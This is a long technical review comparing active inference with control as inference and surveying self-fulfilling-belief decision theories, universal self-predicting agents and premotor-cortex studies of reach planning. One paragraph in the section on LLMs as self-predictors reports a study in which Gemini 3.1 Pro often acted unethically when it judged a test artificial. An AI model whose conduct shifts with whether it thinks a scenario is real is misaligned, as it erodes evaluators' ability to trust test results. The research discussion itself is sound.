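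In control as inference, the goal doesn't change the rat's model of the maze, which gives an even chance of food in each arm. The goal enters as added evidence, through the optimality variable. In active inference, the goal is a prior belief about what the agent will observe. If ln p̃(o) equals the reward plus a constant, the two frameworks value observations in the same way, but they treat information differently. Expected free energy falls as the agent's beliefs move further from where they started, whereas the corresponding term in control as inference penalises such movement. Millidge and colleagues confirm that this difference comes from where the goal is placed. When they instead build the preferences into the probability of an observation given a state, active inference turns into control as inference for an agent that can see the state.

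This affects how the agents explore. Suppose the rat has four moves that it likes equally, and only one of them leads to an informative card. Control as inference rewards entropy in the choice of action, so it picks each move 25% of the time. This is random exploration, and the agent finds the card only by luck. Active inference picks the move that leads to the card with a probability of 40% when γ = 1 and 84% when γ = 4. Millidge and colleagues call this goal-directed exploration and argue that it should in theory need far fewer attempts than random exploration.

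They also see a philosophical difference. Control as inference fits the common engineering view that perception should give a true picture of the world, which a separate system then uses to plan. Active inference blurs the boundary between perception and planning by biasing the picture towards what the agent wants. To plan with this picture, the agent still needs unbiased predictions of what each action will lead to, so the definition of G contains both q and p̃.

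In *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020) think the difference in goals matters less. They regard the optimality variable as merely a general way to turn any cost into a probability. If the cost depends on observations, they can treat a desired future observation like a measurement. The agent then fits its model to what it has observed so far to work out where it is, and to what it would like to observe from now on to work out what to do. On this view, active inference is control as inference for an agent that can't see the full state.

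In a simple simulated system with a two-part state, the method estimates the state for the first 50 steps while random controls act on the system, then switches to control and finds the same solution as a standard optimal controller. The paper argues that this makes active inference easier to compare with established methods, and notes that it had not yet matched the most advanced of them in controlling movement.

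I think both papers are right, but about different quantities. Imohiosen and colleagues treat the desired observation as data, so their free energy contains no reward for information gain. They unify how the agents pursue goals and estimate states. The difference that Millidge and colleagues describe reappears once the agent scores policies by expected free energy.

### What control as inference leaves out

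*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, makes a related criticism without appealing to active inference. In its usual form, control as inference replaces an unknown reward with its average. It therefore treats an action known to give a reward of 0 like one that may give 2 or −2, although trying the second could be much more useful.

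In their example, an agent plays many rounds with 100 buttons. The first always pays 1. The second either always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal odds. The other 98 pay 0.999. The agent should try the second button once, because if it pays 2, the agent can keep pressing it, and if it pays −2, the agent has lost only 3 compared with pressing the first.

This strategy earns 1.5 less on average than an agent that knew the answer from the start, however many buttons there are. An agent using control as inference calculates an average reward of 0 for the second button and about 1 for each of the others. If it picks each button with probability proportional to the exponential of that button's average reward, it presses the second 0.4% of the time. If the second button gives a reward of 2, the agent needs about 270 presses on average to find out. Multiplying the rewards by 5 lowers the probability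 of pressing that button to 0.007%, so finding out takes much longer.

Ideally, an agent would plan with all future observations in mind, as the expected-reward rat did. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so this is feasible only for very simple problems. O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a method called K-learning, which requires less computation. It takes the exponential of each possible reward and then averages the results, instead of averaging the rewards first. The second button then gets a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76, compared with e¹ = 2.72 for the first. If the agent multiplies the rewards by 5, it presses the second button 43% of the time.

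Averaging exponentials also made the planner in the lottery example count on luck. That was a mistake because each ticket had the same poor odds however many the agent bought. Here, though, the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, and one press removes it. The full version of K-learning adds a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action, so the optimism fades as the agent learns.

On the button problem, K-learning loses at most 2.2 on average and Thompson sampling loses 2. Control as inference loses more as the number of buttons grows, even at its best setting. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid where the agent gets the only large reward by moving right at every step. With 20 steps, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, but control as inference did not. O'Donoghue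 and colleagues acknowledge that control as inference performs extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty.

Unlike active inference, K-learning favours an uncertain action only because the action might bring a high reward, so it would ignore the card about the light in another building. Thompson sampling can ignore even a useful card. It samples one possible location for the food and picks the best action for that location, so if reading the card reduced the reward at all, it would go straight into the sampled arm.

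### Does expected free energy follow from free energy?

Supporters of active inference often present the curiosity of its agents as a consequence of a deeper principle, that living things minimise variational free energy. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy must believe it will choose policies with low free energy in the future, or it would choose policies that violate the principle. Since the agent doesn't know what it will observe, they say, it has to use an expected value.

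Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley object that this argument doesn't establish which future quantity the agent should minimise. Variational free energy compares the model with what the agent believes after an observation. They argue that the natural extension to the future does the same:

E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy uses q(s | π), the belief before the observation, while the natural extension uses q(s | o), the belief after it. The two quantities differ by exactly the information gain. In the maze, the card scores 1.97 under the natural extension, and subtracting the information gain of 0.69 gives its expected free energy of 1.27. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for information is built into expected free energy and does not come from minimising free energy.

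They add that the natural extension discourages exploration, since one way of splitting it contains a penalty for information gain. That claim seems too strong for the maze. With exact inference and preferences over observations, the other term cancels the penalty, leaving only −E[ln p̃(o)]. The card and the wall both score 1.97, so the rat is indifferent between them. Indifference is still enough to support the objection, because the principle was supposed to explain why the rat reads the card.

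Their proposed replacement is the KL divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it desires, taken over states and observations together. It keeps the same reward for information and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made its observation, but it removes the penalty for ambiguity. Suppose a screen shows one of two colours at random, and the rat likes each as much as a pointing card. The screen reveals nothing about the food, so its expected free energy is 1.97, the same as the wall's. Under the replacement, the screen scores 1.27, the same as the card.

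### Putting the missing terms into the inference

Nuijten and colleagues offer a partial reply. They start from an ordinary model with preferences and multiply it by extra factors, called epistemic priors, that favour informative actions, states and observations. Their first theorem gives the variational free energy of the enlarged model exactly. It equals the free energy F of the original model plus the following terms for each step:

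2H(o | s, θ) − H(next state | state, action) − H(o | s)

Here θ stands for fixed facts that the agent doesn't know, such as the layout of a maze. The middle term favours plans that could lead to a range of next states. The other two terms add up to the ambiguity, H(o | s, θ), minus the information that the observation gives about θ, H(o | s) − H(o | s, θ), which Nuijten and colleagues call novelty. If θ is the location of the food, the card has an ambiguity of 0 and a novelty of 1 bit, so these two terms add up to −1 bit. For the wall, they add up to 0.

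The theorem shows that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimising a variational free energy. I don't think this fully answers the objection. The epistemic priors depend on the same trial distribution that the agent is trying to find, and they reward information because the designer chose them to. Nuijten and colleagues accept that active inference's only distinctive commitment is its choice of entropy terms. They specify which terms produce curiosity, but they don't derive curiosity from a principle that didn't already include it.

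Nuijten and colleagues also argue that these terms aren't enough for planning. The enlarged model still gives credit for uncertainty about the action, so the rat would sometimes stay and look at the wall even though the card has a better score. They therefore add the planning correction, which cancels this credit.

Nuijten and colleagues tested five planners in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each planner in each world.

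- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden holes. It has noisy sensors, but it can spend a move on a scan that makes all its later readings nearly exact.
- In RockSample, three rocks are each equally likely to be good or bad. Collecting a good one earns 2, collecting a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock, and the reading is more reliable from close up.
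- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster. A scan sharpens only one reading, which may show that a pit is near but not where it is.

| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Also with the term for next states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
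| Earlier active inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All the corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method did as well as the full one in Frozen Lake, because a scan there permanently reduces ambiguity. In the other two worlds, scanning or checking is useful only for what a single reading reveals, and the earlier method assigns no value to that information. In RockSample, only the full planner checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The other four planners went straight to the exit.

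These results are strong evidence that novelty matters for planners of this kind, but they provide much less evidence about the planning correction. The only planner without that correction also lacked all the others, and adding it made a clear difference only in Wumpus World, where success rose from 1.2% to 5.5%. No planner had the information terms without the planning correction, so the experiment can't show how much the full planner depends on it. Nuijten and colleagues also had to tune the method's updates separately for each world, and they have no proof that the method converges.

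The experiments also leave out an expected-reward planner that takes its later observations into account, which did well in the maze. In the plans that Nuijten and colleagues compare, an action can depend on the agent's position but not on the result of an earlier check. Collecting an unchecked rock is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so a planner that ignores its future readings should leave all three. A planner that takes them into account would move onto each rock's square, where the reading is exact, check the rock, and collect it only if it is good. This strategy is worth 1 per rock, or 4 in total with the exit, about the same as the full planner earned. Such a planner would not need a separate reward for information in RockSample, but it would have to consider every possible sequence of readings.

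## If believing makes it so, how is a good action selected?

In active inference, an arm moves because the brain keeps predicting that it will. If a belief about an action can make the action happen, evidence no longer determines which belief to hold. Suppose a runner trains whenever she is sure she will and stays home whenever she is sure she won't. Either belief would turn out correct, but only the first helps her win races. Theories of self-fulfilling belief have to explain how an agent arrives at the belief with the better result.

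Some beliefs about one's own actions make themselves false, and an agent with such beliefs may find it hard to settle on any action.

### Deliberation that changes its own evidence

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city written in his appointment book, which is based on excellent predictions of where the man will be. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) describes how the man's deliberation goes in circles. If he expects to stay, Death is probably coming to Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. But once he expects to ride to Aleppo, Death is probably going there, so Damascus looks better.

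The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), models deliberation as a gradual shift in credences. The agent becomes more confident that he will do an act when it looks better than the status quo, which is the utility he currently expects from the whole situation. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator by Wolfgang Schwarz, uses this version of the rule:

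new P(A) = (k P(A) + C(A)) / (k + ΣC)

Here C(A) is the amount by which the expected utility of A exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. A higher k makes the credences move more slowly.

Suppose surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and the book is never wrong. The man starts with a 20% credence that he will go to Aleppo, and k is 10.

1. He thinks there is a 20% chance that Death will be in Aleppo. Going there is therefore worth 8, and staying is worth 2.
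2. The status quo is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, so Aleppo exceeds it by 4.8.
3. His credence in going rises to (10 × 0.2 + 4.8)/(10 + 4.8), or 46%.
4. Aleppo is now worth 5.4 and Damascus 4.6. His credence rises to 48%, then 49%, and approaches 50%.

At 50%, each city is worth 5, so he has no reason to change his credences further, which makes 50% a fixed point. If k were 1, he would overshoot to 86%, fall back to 12%, and end up swinging between 11% and 89%. According to Armendt, deliberation always reaches the fixed point in this problem if the credences move continuously, while a deliberator whose credences move in jumps may have to make the jumps smaller over time to reach it.

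Deliberation has made the man less certain of what he will do, raising his uncertainty from 0.72 bits at the start to 1 bit at the resting point. The resting point needn't be at 50%. If the journey to Aleppo subtracted 1 from his utility, he would settle at a 45% credence in going, where each city has an expected utility of 4.5.

### What should he do at the resting point?

A credence of 50% does not settle where the man should go. Armendt compares three answers. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational agent must be at the resting point when he acts. James Joyce holds that the agent should use any free information before deciding, including what his own deliberation reveals, and that this takes him to the resting point. Armendt thinks that causal decision theory applies at every moment, so if the man runs out of time at 46%, he should go to Aleppo, because it is worth more given his beliefs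 at that moment. All three agree that the cities are tied at the resting point, and Armendt advises recognising the tie early and just picking one.

He uses the same account to answer an objection by Andy Egan. In Egan's example, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion causes people both to shoot and to miss. For illustration, suppose that 80% of those who shoot have the lesion, that 10% of those who don't shoot have it, and that shooters miss if and only if they have it. When Mary is 10% confident that she will shoot, she thinks there is a 17% chance she has the lesion, so shooting is worth 6.6. If she becomes certain that she will shoot, that chance rises to 80%, and shooting is worth −6.

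Egan concludes that causal decision theory recommends an irrational shot. Armendt replies that the theory recommends shooting only while Mary holds beliefs that she loses as she leans towards shooting. He thinks Egan's intuition comes from following her deliberation for one step and then stopping. After another step, she expects not to shoot, so she concludes that she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. With these numbers, her confidence that she will shoot settles at 57%. This answers the charge that the theory always recommends shooting. But the theory permits shooting at that point, so anyone who finds shooting plainly irrational will still object.

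In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz asks what the 50% in Damascus means. If it is only a credence, the theory yields a belief about what the man will do, but Schwarz wants a theory that connects beliefs and desires to behaviour. He prefers to treat indecision as a state that causes one act or the other by chance, which is the policy reading. *Dynamic Deliberation* similarly treats the resting probabilities as the best estimate of what the agent would do if forced to choose.

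The policy reading has a problem of its own, because Death might foresee how the man's indecision will end. Suppose Death always foresees this, but foresees an outright decision only 60% of the time. Staying undecided then means certain death. Deciding on Aleppo gives the man a 40% chance of surviving, but once he has decided, he thinks Damascus would have given him 60%. So he can't settle on either city or on indecision. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should choose a city outright, since whichever one he chose, the other would look better.

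Dmitri Gallow replies that the problem has an equilibrium even if indecision counts as a third option. In that equilibrium, the man gives indecision no probability and splits his probability evenly between the cities. But if that even split is a state of indecision, the theory both requires and forbids indecision, so Gallow thinks its defenders shouldn't count indecision as an option.

### Holding only beliefs that stay true

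The man in Damascus has one resting point, but the runner has two and needs to reach the better one. Abram Demski proposes a theory for cases like hers in *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, and credits many of its ideas to Scott Garrabrant and others. He mentions the Harry Potter books, where a traveller can pass through a wall to a hidden railway platform only if she believes she can. A traveller who starts with no confidence that she can pass through will never do so, so her experience will never show that she was wrong.

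Demski therefore doesn't give the agent a starting distribution. Instead, her beliefs are a map, f, which takes any distribution p that she might hold and returns the distribution f(p) of what would happen if she held it. For most facts, such as tomorrow's weather, f returns the same distribution whatever she believes. She then follows two rules:

1. She may hold p only if f(p) = p, so that p remains correct once she holds it.
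2. Among the distributions that satisfy this rule, she holds the one with the highest expected utility.

The first rule can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the man in Damascus goes to Aleppo whenever his credence in going is below one half, and stays otherwise. Then no credence is correct. Demski avoids this by requiring f to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point here. If the chance of going to Aleppo fell steeply but smoothly as the man's credence rose past one half, the chance and the credence would be equal at some point close to one half. Demski treats continuity as a limit on how exactly agents know themselves rather than a fact about how the world responds.

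A map can also have many fixed points. If it specifies only that two events always happen together, every distribution in which they do is a fixed point. Such a map constrains the agent much as a partial plan does, by ruling out some combinations of events without choosing among the rest.

If a robot's motor responds to the robot's credence that the motor will run, choosing a credence settles how the motor behaves, so the theory doesn't need a special category of actions. Demski compares the fingers that type his words to the troops a general moves. On this view, both respond to where someone expects them to go.

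### A motor that responds to a credence

A review published with *FixDT* gives two rules by which a motor might respond. Let p be the robot's credence that the motor will run, and f(p) the probability that it does. One motor amplifies any departure from 50%, and the other damps it:

Amplifying: f(p) = ½ + ½ ∛(2p − 1)

Damping: f(p) = ½ + ½ (2p − 1)³

| Robot's credence | Amplifying motor runs | Damping motor runs |
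|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 49.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 50.4% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 76% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Both motors have fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, but credences between those points move in opposite directions. Suppose the robot repeatedly changes its credence to match how often the motor ran. With the amplifying motor, a credence of 0.6 rises to 0.79, then 0.92, then 0.97. The fixed points at 0 and 1 attract nearby credences, while the one at 0.5 repels them. With the damping motor, a credence of 0.9 falls to 0.76, then 0.57, then 0.50, so 0.5 attracts nearby credences while 0 and 1 repel them.

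If running the motor is worth 10 and leaving it off is worth 4, a robot that knows either map will choose a credence of 1 and get 10. The differences between the motors matter when the robot has to learn the map from experience.

### Which fixed points can an agent learn?

The robot sees only whether the motor runs, so it can't simply try each credence and read off f(p). Demski imagines that the robot's overall map is a weighted average of several candidate maps, and that the robot gives more weight to the ones that pushed its credence towards what then happened.

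Suppose the robot with the damping motor aims for a credence of 1, but small errors in its map leave it at 0.99. The motor then runs only 97% of the time, so candidates that pushed the credence down gain weight, and the credence falls to 0.97. The motor then runs 92% of the time, then 79%, 60% and 50%. Each correction is in the right direction, but it also changes the frequency the robot is trying to match. With the amplifying motor, a robot at 0.9 finds that the motor runs 96% of the time, so its corrections move its credence towards 1. Demski concludes that agents can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones, though his argument is a sketch, not a proof.

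Attraction helps only an agent whose credence gets close enough. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true map of the amplifying motor and to a pessimistic map, on which the motor runs half as often as the robot expects. A credence of 1 is no longer a fixed point, because the two maps average 0.75 there. The average is below the credence everywhere except at 0, so the only fixed point is certainty that the motor won't run. The motor then stays off, which fits both maps equally well, so the pessimistic map never loses weight. Like the program in the five-and-ten problem, the robot never tests its mistake.

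According to the review, the prospects are better for agents that can use attracting points. In its example, an agent watches two switches. One responds to the agent's credence as the amplifying motor does, and the other is a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it gives each possibility 50%, one of its fixed points is a 68% credence that the left switch will be on. The left switch will then be on 85% of the time if it responds to the agent and 50% of the time if it is the coin, so a record of mostly "on" is evidence of control. Once the agent is 90% sure that it controls the left switch, its credence that the switch will be on can rise to 93%. If the responsive switch damps instead of amplifying, 50% is the only fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose.

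The reviewer doesn't see what is wrong with restricting agents to attracting points. Demski objects that these points can be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. His example is a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its reports frighten depositors, so there are always about 5% more runs than it forecast. If each week it honestly forecasts the previous week's number, 100 runs a week become 163 after ten weeks. If it forecast no runs, there would be none, but each honest correction moves its forecast further from zero.

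### Borrowing a bias towards success

Active inference appears to offer a remedy by biasing the agent's predictions towards what the agent prefers. Demski considers adding this bias in two places.

The first is the motor. If the motor ran with the probability that the robot assigned, every credence would be a fixed point and none would be attracting. Suppose instead that the motor doubled the odds of running before acting on them, because running is the better outcome. A credence of 0.1 would become 0.18, then 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64, and continue towards 1. Certainty that the motor will run would be an attracting fixed point, and certainty that it won't would be a repelling one. But someone has to build into the motor the knowledge that running is better. The more situations the motor has to handle, the more of the decision it makes, and at the extreme it might as well choose the best action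 itself. Demski calls this "actuator decision theory", and it returns to the ordinary picture that he wanted to replace.

The second place is the belief. The network's executives could tell reporters to cut each honest forecast by 10%. Each week's runs would then be 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the previous week's, so 100 runs a week would fall to 57 after ten weeks. Demski doubts that the published numbers would still be probabilities, since the network would no longer be trying to make them accurate. Viewers could also notice the cut and reverse it, which would restart the rise. A muscle may not correct for an optimistic prediction in this way, so whether the bias works depends on whether the world responds to the agent's stated number or to what she really expects.

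### Pulling gently on a goal

Richard Ngo's belief webs (2026) are an attempt to keep the useful part of this bias. In a belief web, each belief has to fit the beliefs near it, but the whole needn't be consistent. Actions are beliefs that come true because the agent holds them. Ngo illustrates the difficulty with a runner who has these credences:

- She has a 36% chance of winning next month's race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't.
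- She is 25% confident that she will train.
- She is therefore 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 12% confident that she will win.

Suppose she represents her goal by raising her credence in winning to 28%. If she still believes she has a 36% chance of winning with training and a 4% chance without it, her credence t that she will train has to satisfy 0.36t + 0.04(1 − t) = 0.28, so it rises to 75%. Since that belief is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train.

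Ngo finds two faults with this. First, a runner who wants to win and has no reason to avoid training should train for certain, whereas the 75% depends on the arbitrary choice of 28% as the target. Second, if she raised her credence in winning to 50%, no amount of training would make that credence correct, so she would have to change her other beliefs to exaggerate how well training works.

The second fault can appear even at 28% if she treats the higher credence as ordinary evidence. Winners are more likely than losers to have trained, so her credence that she will train would rise, but only to 34%, while her estimate of her chances of winning if she trains would rise from 36% to 62%. Most of her wish to win would have become a false belief about how much training helps. The planner who counted on winning the lottery made the same kind of mistake.

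Ngo's remedy is to replace the fixed target with a force, which he calls a drive, that pulls the credence in winning upwards. The drive barely moves her beliefs about the effect of training, because evidence constrains them. But it can raise her credence that she will train all the way to 1, because any credence in that would fulfil itself and so evidence doesn't constrain it.

In a simple model of how this could work, the evidence holds the 36% in place like a spring, and the drive pulls on it with a force of 0.01. When the spring balances the drive, she is certain to train and thinks that training gives her a 37% chance of winning. With a force of 0.001, she thinks the chance is 36.1% and is still certain to train, although her credence that she will train takes longer to reach certainty. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives become arbitrarily small compared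 with the evidence. He credits a version of this idea to the researcher known as Davidad.

This also lets Ngo explain procrastination. Someone may believe that training is best and still expect to stay at home out of long habit. In his view, she will train only if she also believes that she is someone who acts on her good ideas.

Ngo admits that a belief web may get stuck. Suppose the runner has to enter the race as well as train. Doing both is worth 10, doing neither is worth 0, and doing just one is worth −1. If she starts 5% confident of each and treats them as independent, raising her credence in training lowers the expected value, because she probably won't enter. The same is true of entering. Gentle forces therefore push both credences down to zero, though they would push both up if each had started above 8.3%. FixDT would choose to do both, but it would first have to find all the fixed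 points. Ngo hopes that an agent could escape by exploring a hypothetical without interference from its present beliefs. He hasn't worked out how, and he leaves open how to treat beliefs about beliefs and what makes a belief about a vague, high-level concept true.

### Defining an action by the belief that causes it

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), a post written with Ngo's guidance, applies these ideas to language models. It defines actions as some of the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them. "I grab that glass of water" qualifies, because the speaker grabs the glass whenever she believes she will.

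Being hydrated isn't an action, but believing that she will be hydrated is also self-fulfilling if it leads her to drink. The post therefore picks out the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything she has learned about how her beliefs control her body. Once we know that she believes she will grab the glass, also knowing that she believes she will be hydrated doesn't help us predict how her arm will move.

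The post then defines a goal as a belief that is probable and depends on the agent's actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" isn't, because the agent's actions don't affect it. This definition is too broad, because it counts the runner's expectation that training will wear out her shoes as a goal. The post acknowledges that the definition also excludes goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

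The evidence that language models work this way is thin and comes mainly from a Google DeepMind case study of its model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often behaved unethically even when it recognised that a test was artificial, and it did so more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. The post suggests that Gemini was continuing the scenario in the most coherent way, but a model with the stable goal of doing what a test seems to require might behave the same way. The study used another language model to classify Gemini's reasoning. It didn't measure Gemini's credences about its own actions or test whether raising one made the action more likely. The post also states that its account still lacks a full mathematical model.

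### Universal agents that predict their own choices

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans by searching through its possible future actions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replace most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a distribution over environments, as AIXI does, and a second distribution over the policies it might itself be following. It calculates the value of each action it could take now, assuming it will later act as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. It then uses that choice to update its prediction of its later behaviour.

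These credences represent later choices, as the blogger's forecast about idea X did, and don't cause actions. Spohn and Levi could therefore allow them too.

At the fork in the road, the left road leads to restaurants worth 2 and 0, and both restaurants on the right are worth 1.5. Suppose a woman is 20% confident that she will pick the better restaurant when she gets there, and otherwise expects to pick at random. The left road is then worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so she turns right. But each time she chooses the better of two options elsewhere, the odds that she is a good chooser double. After three such choices, she is 67% confident of choosing well. The left road is now worth 1.67, so she turns left.

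Catt and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the expected value of Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's. They make two important assumptions. First, the policies Self-AIXI considers must include the one it actually follows. Second, its prospects mustn't be much worse after actions it avoids than after those it takes. The woman's example shows why they need the second assumption. If she learned only from her own evenings on the right, where the restaurants are equally good, she would never find out that she chooses well. Turning right would look best at every step, and she would lose 0.5 each night. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the second assumption except in some exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

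Self-AIXI, like AIXI, is incomputable, so the experiments compared computable approximations of the two. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that combine the two in a single distribution over "universes", each of which contains both the agent and everything around it. The agent's action is therefore evidence about the world.

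This changes how it treats agents like itself. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent is 60% confident that the other player is its exact copy, and otherwise expects the other to cooperate half the time. Cooperating is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, and defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so it cooperates. In this example, it cooperates whenever it is more than 43% confident that it faces a copy. Self-AIXI would defect, because its choice doesn't change its beliefs about the other player.

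Treating one's own action as evidence can lead to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Meulemans and colleagues guard against such errors mainly by assuming that the agent gives some probability to the actual universe, including itself, an assumption they call a grain of truth. They prove that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. They also require every action to have a nonzero probability, so that the agent can always condition on it.

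The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding a correct description of the agent to those beliefs may change what it does and make the description wrong. Meulemans and colleagues therefore construct a predictor that can consistently predict programs that use it. This is another fixed point, and a similar construction gives Self-AIXI the first assumption that Catt and colleagues had left unproved. No real computer could run the construction.

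Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agent acts *as if* its action decided which universe it lives in, because each choice rules out the universes in which it chose otherwise. But the convergence theorem covers only the course the agent actually takes, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent is right about actions it never tries. Under further assumptions, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead comes to act like one that plans without limit, because it learns to predict its own short plans and builds each new plan on those predictions.

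### Does the maximising step come back?

Ngo objects that FixDT still uses an arg max, because its second rule tells the agent to take the best fixed point. He thinks this brings back problems such as five-and-ten, and it may also require the agent to find every fixed point before it can act. If the blogger's beliefs about 20 yes-or-no features all fulfilled themselves, she would have over a million fixed points to compare, at least as many as the posts an ordinary planner has to compare.

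The same objection applies to the other theories. Self-AIXI and its embedded successor take the action with the highest value, although they look only a few steps ahead. Skyrms's deliberator compares each act with the status quo. Belief webs have no explicit arg max, but the drives move self-fulfilling beliefs in whichever direction makes the goal more likely. This process climbs towards a maximum but may not find the highest one, as the example of the runner who had to enter the race as well as train shows.

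A defender of FixDT can reply that the theory was always meant to include preferences. The agent decides once, by settling on a distribution, instead of forming beliefs first and then choosing an action. The theory also covers cases in which a belief has effects, such as the traveller's confidence at the wall. An ordinary planner with a fixed credence of zero would never walk into the wall, however well it maximised.

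This reply works, but part of the objection still stands. If two beliefs would each fulfil themselves, that is no reason to prefer one over the other. The preference has to come from comparing their outcomes, or from someone who built that comparison into the motor or the drives. The comparison also helps only when there is more than one fixed point. In the Damascus case the only fixed point is at 50%, and the man still has to pick a city.

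## Do brains and language models keep several actions in play?

A theorist can give the man in Damascus a 50% chance of picking each city, whatever is happening in his brain. Researchers have to look inside a brain or a language model while the choice is still open to find out whether anything there corresponds to these probabilities.

Suppose a man sees a mug on his left and a glass on his right, and over 100 similar occasions he reaches for the mug 70 times. At least three processes could produce this record:

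- His brain prepares both reaches every time, and prepares each one more strongly the more likely he is to make it. This would be a distribution over actions within a single decision.
- His brain prepares both reaches, but how strongly it prepares each one has nothing to do with how likely he is to make it. This would be a list of candidates.
- His brain prepares one reach at a time, usually starting with the mug, and replaces that plan if he changes his mind. The 70/30 split would then describe only his record over many occasions.

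Evidence for a distribution therefore has to show that several candidate actions are represented at once during a single decision, with strengths that follow their probabilities. It also has to show that changing these representations changes what the man does, because a brain or network can hold information it never uses. Such experiments bear on the search reading, in which the numbers are a planner's current weights. They can't test the policy reading, because an observer could describe the man by a 70/30 policy in all three cases.

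### Two reaches in the premotor cortex

The dorsal premotor cortex is a region towards the front of the brain that becomes active when a monkey or a person prepares a movement. Many of its cells fire most before a reach in one particular direction, called the cell's preferred direction. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, recorded from these cells while monkeys chose between two reaches. When two possible targets appeared, 43% of the cells with a preferred direction fired if either target lay near that direction. Together, the cells produced two lasting signals, one for each reach. After a delay, a cue identified the correct target. According to the review *Should I stay or should I go?*, the signal for that target then grew stronger and the other faded.

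The early studies recorded through single electrodes and averaged the activity over many trials, so what looks like two candidates competing within one decision could be one plan on some trials and the other plan on the rest. Suppose a cell fires 30 times a second when the monkey plans a reach in the cell's preferred direction and 10 times a second when the monkey plans the opposite reach. If the monkey plans left on half the trials and right on the other half, cells that prefer left and cells that prefer right will both average 20. They would also average 20 if the monkey half-prepared both reaches on every trial.

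Cisek and Kalaska checked for this by counting how often each cell fired above its right-angle level, which is 20 in this example. A cell should exceed that level about half the time if the monkey guesses at random, and more often if the monkey prepares both reaches at once.

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found that this check fails when the monkey favours one side. Suppose it plans to reach right on 90% of trials. A cell that prefers right then exceeds 20 on 90% of trials, including trials where the cue later points left. A cell that prefers left exceeds 20 on only 10% of trials. Including both cells would balance the count, but the analysis keeps only cells that fire more when the two targets lie along their preferred axis than across it. The cell that prefers left averages 12, less than 20, so the analysis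 drops it. In the paper's simulations of monkeys that made only one plan at a time, the check correctly ruled out double plans when the guesses were unbiased, but wrongly indicated them when the guesses were biased.

They then recorded from 108 to 154 premotor cells at once in each of two macaques, so they could read a plan from many cells on one trial instead of from one cell over many trials. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of the screen and vanished briefly, and then one reappeared to show where to reach. On trials with only one target, activity during the blank interval predicted the direction of the reach 97% of the time in one monkey and 98% in the other.

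Dekleva and colleagues scored each moment from 0, for activity that matched a single plan, to 1, for activity that matched both. When they simulated double plans, 84% of the scores for one monkey and 87% for the other were above 0.2. In the real two-target trials, only 6% and 3% were. Yet when they averaged the same recordings over trials in the older way, both reaches seemed to be present. Cisek and Kalaska's method could therefore have given the same result even if their monkeys had made single plans, though this doesn't show that they did.

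The single plans were also linked to what the monkeys did. On trials without a cue, the monkey had to pick a target, and its plan during the blank interval usually predicted its choice. Monkeys started sooner when they had a strong plan for the correct target. They reached for the wrong target on 16% and 27% of the cued trials, and in over 90% of these errors they had either kept their first plan despite the cue or switched away from it and then gone back.

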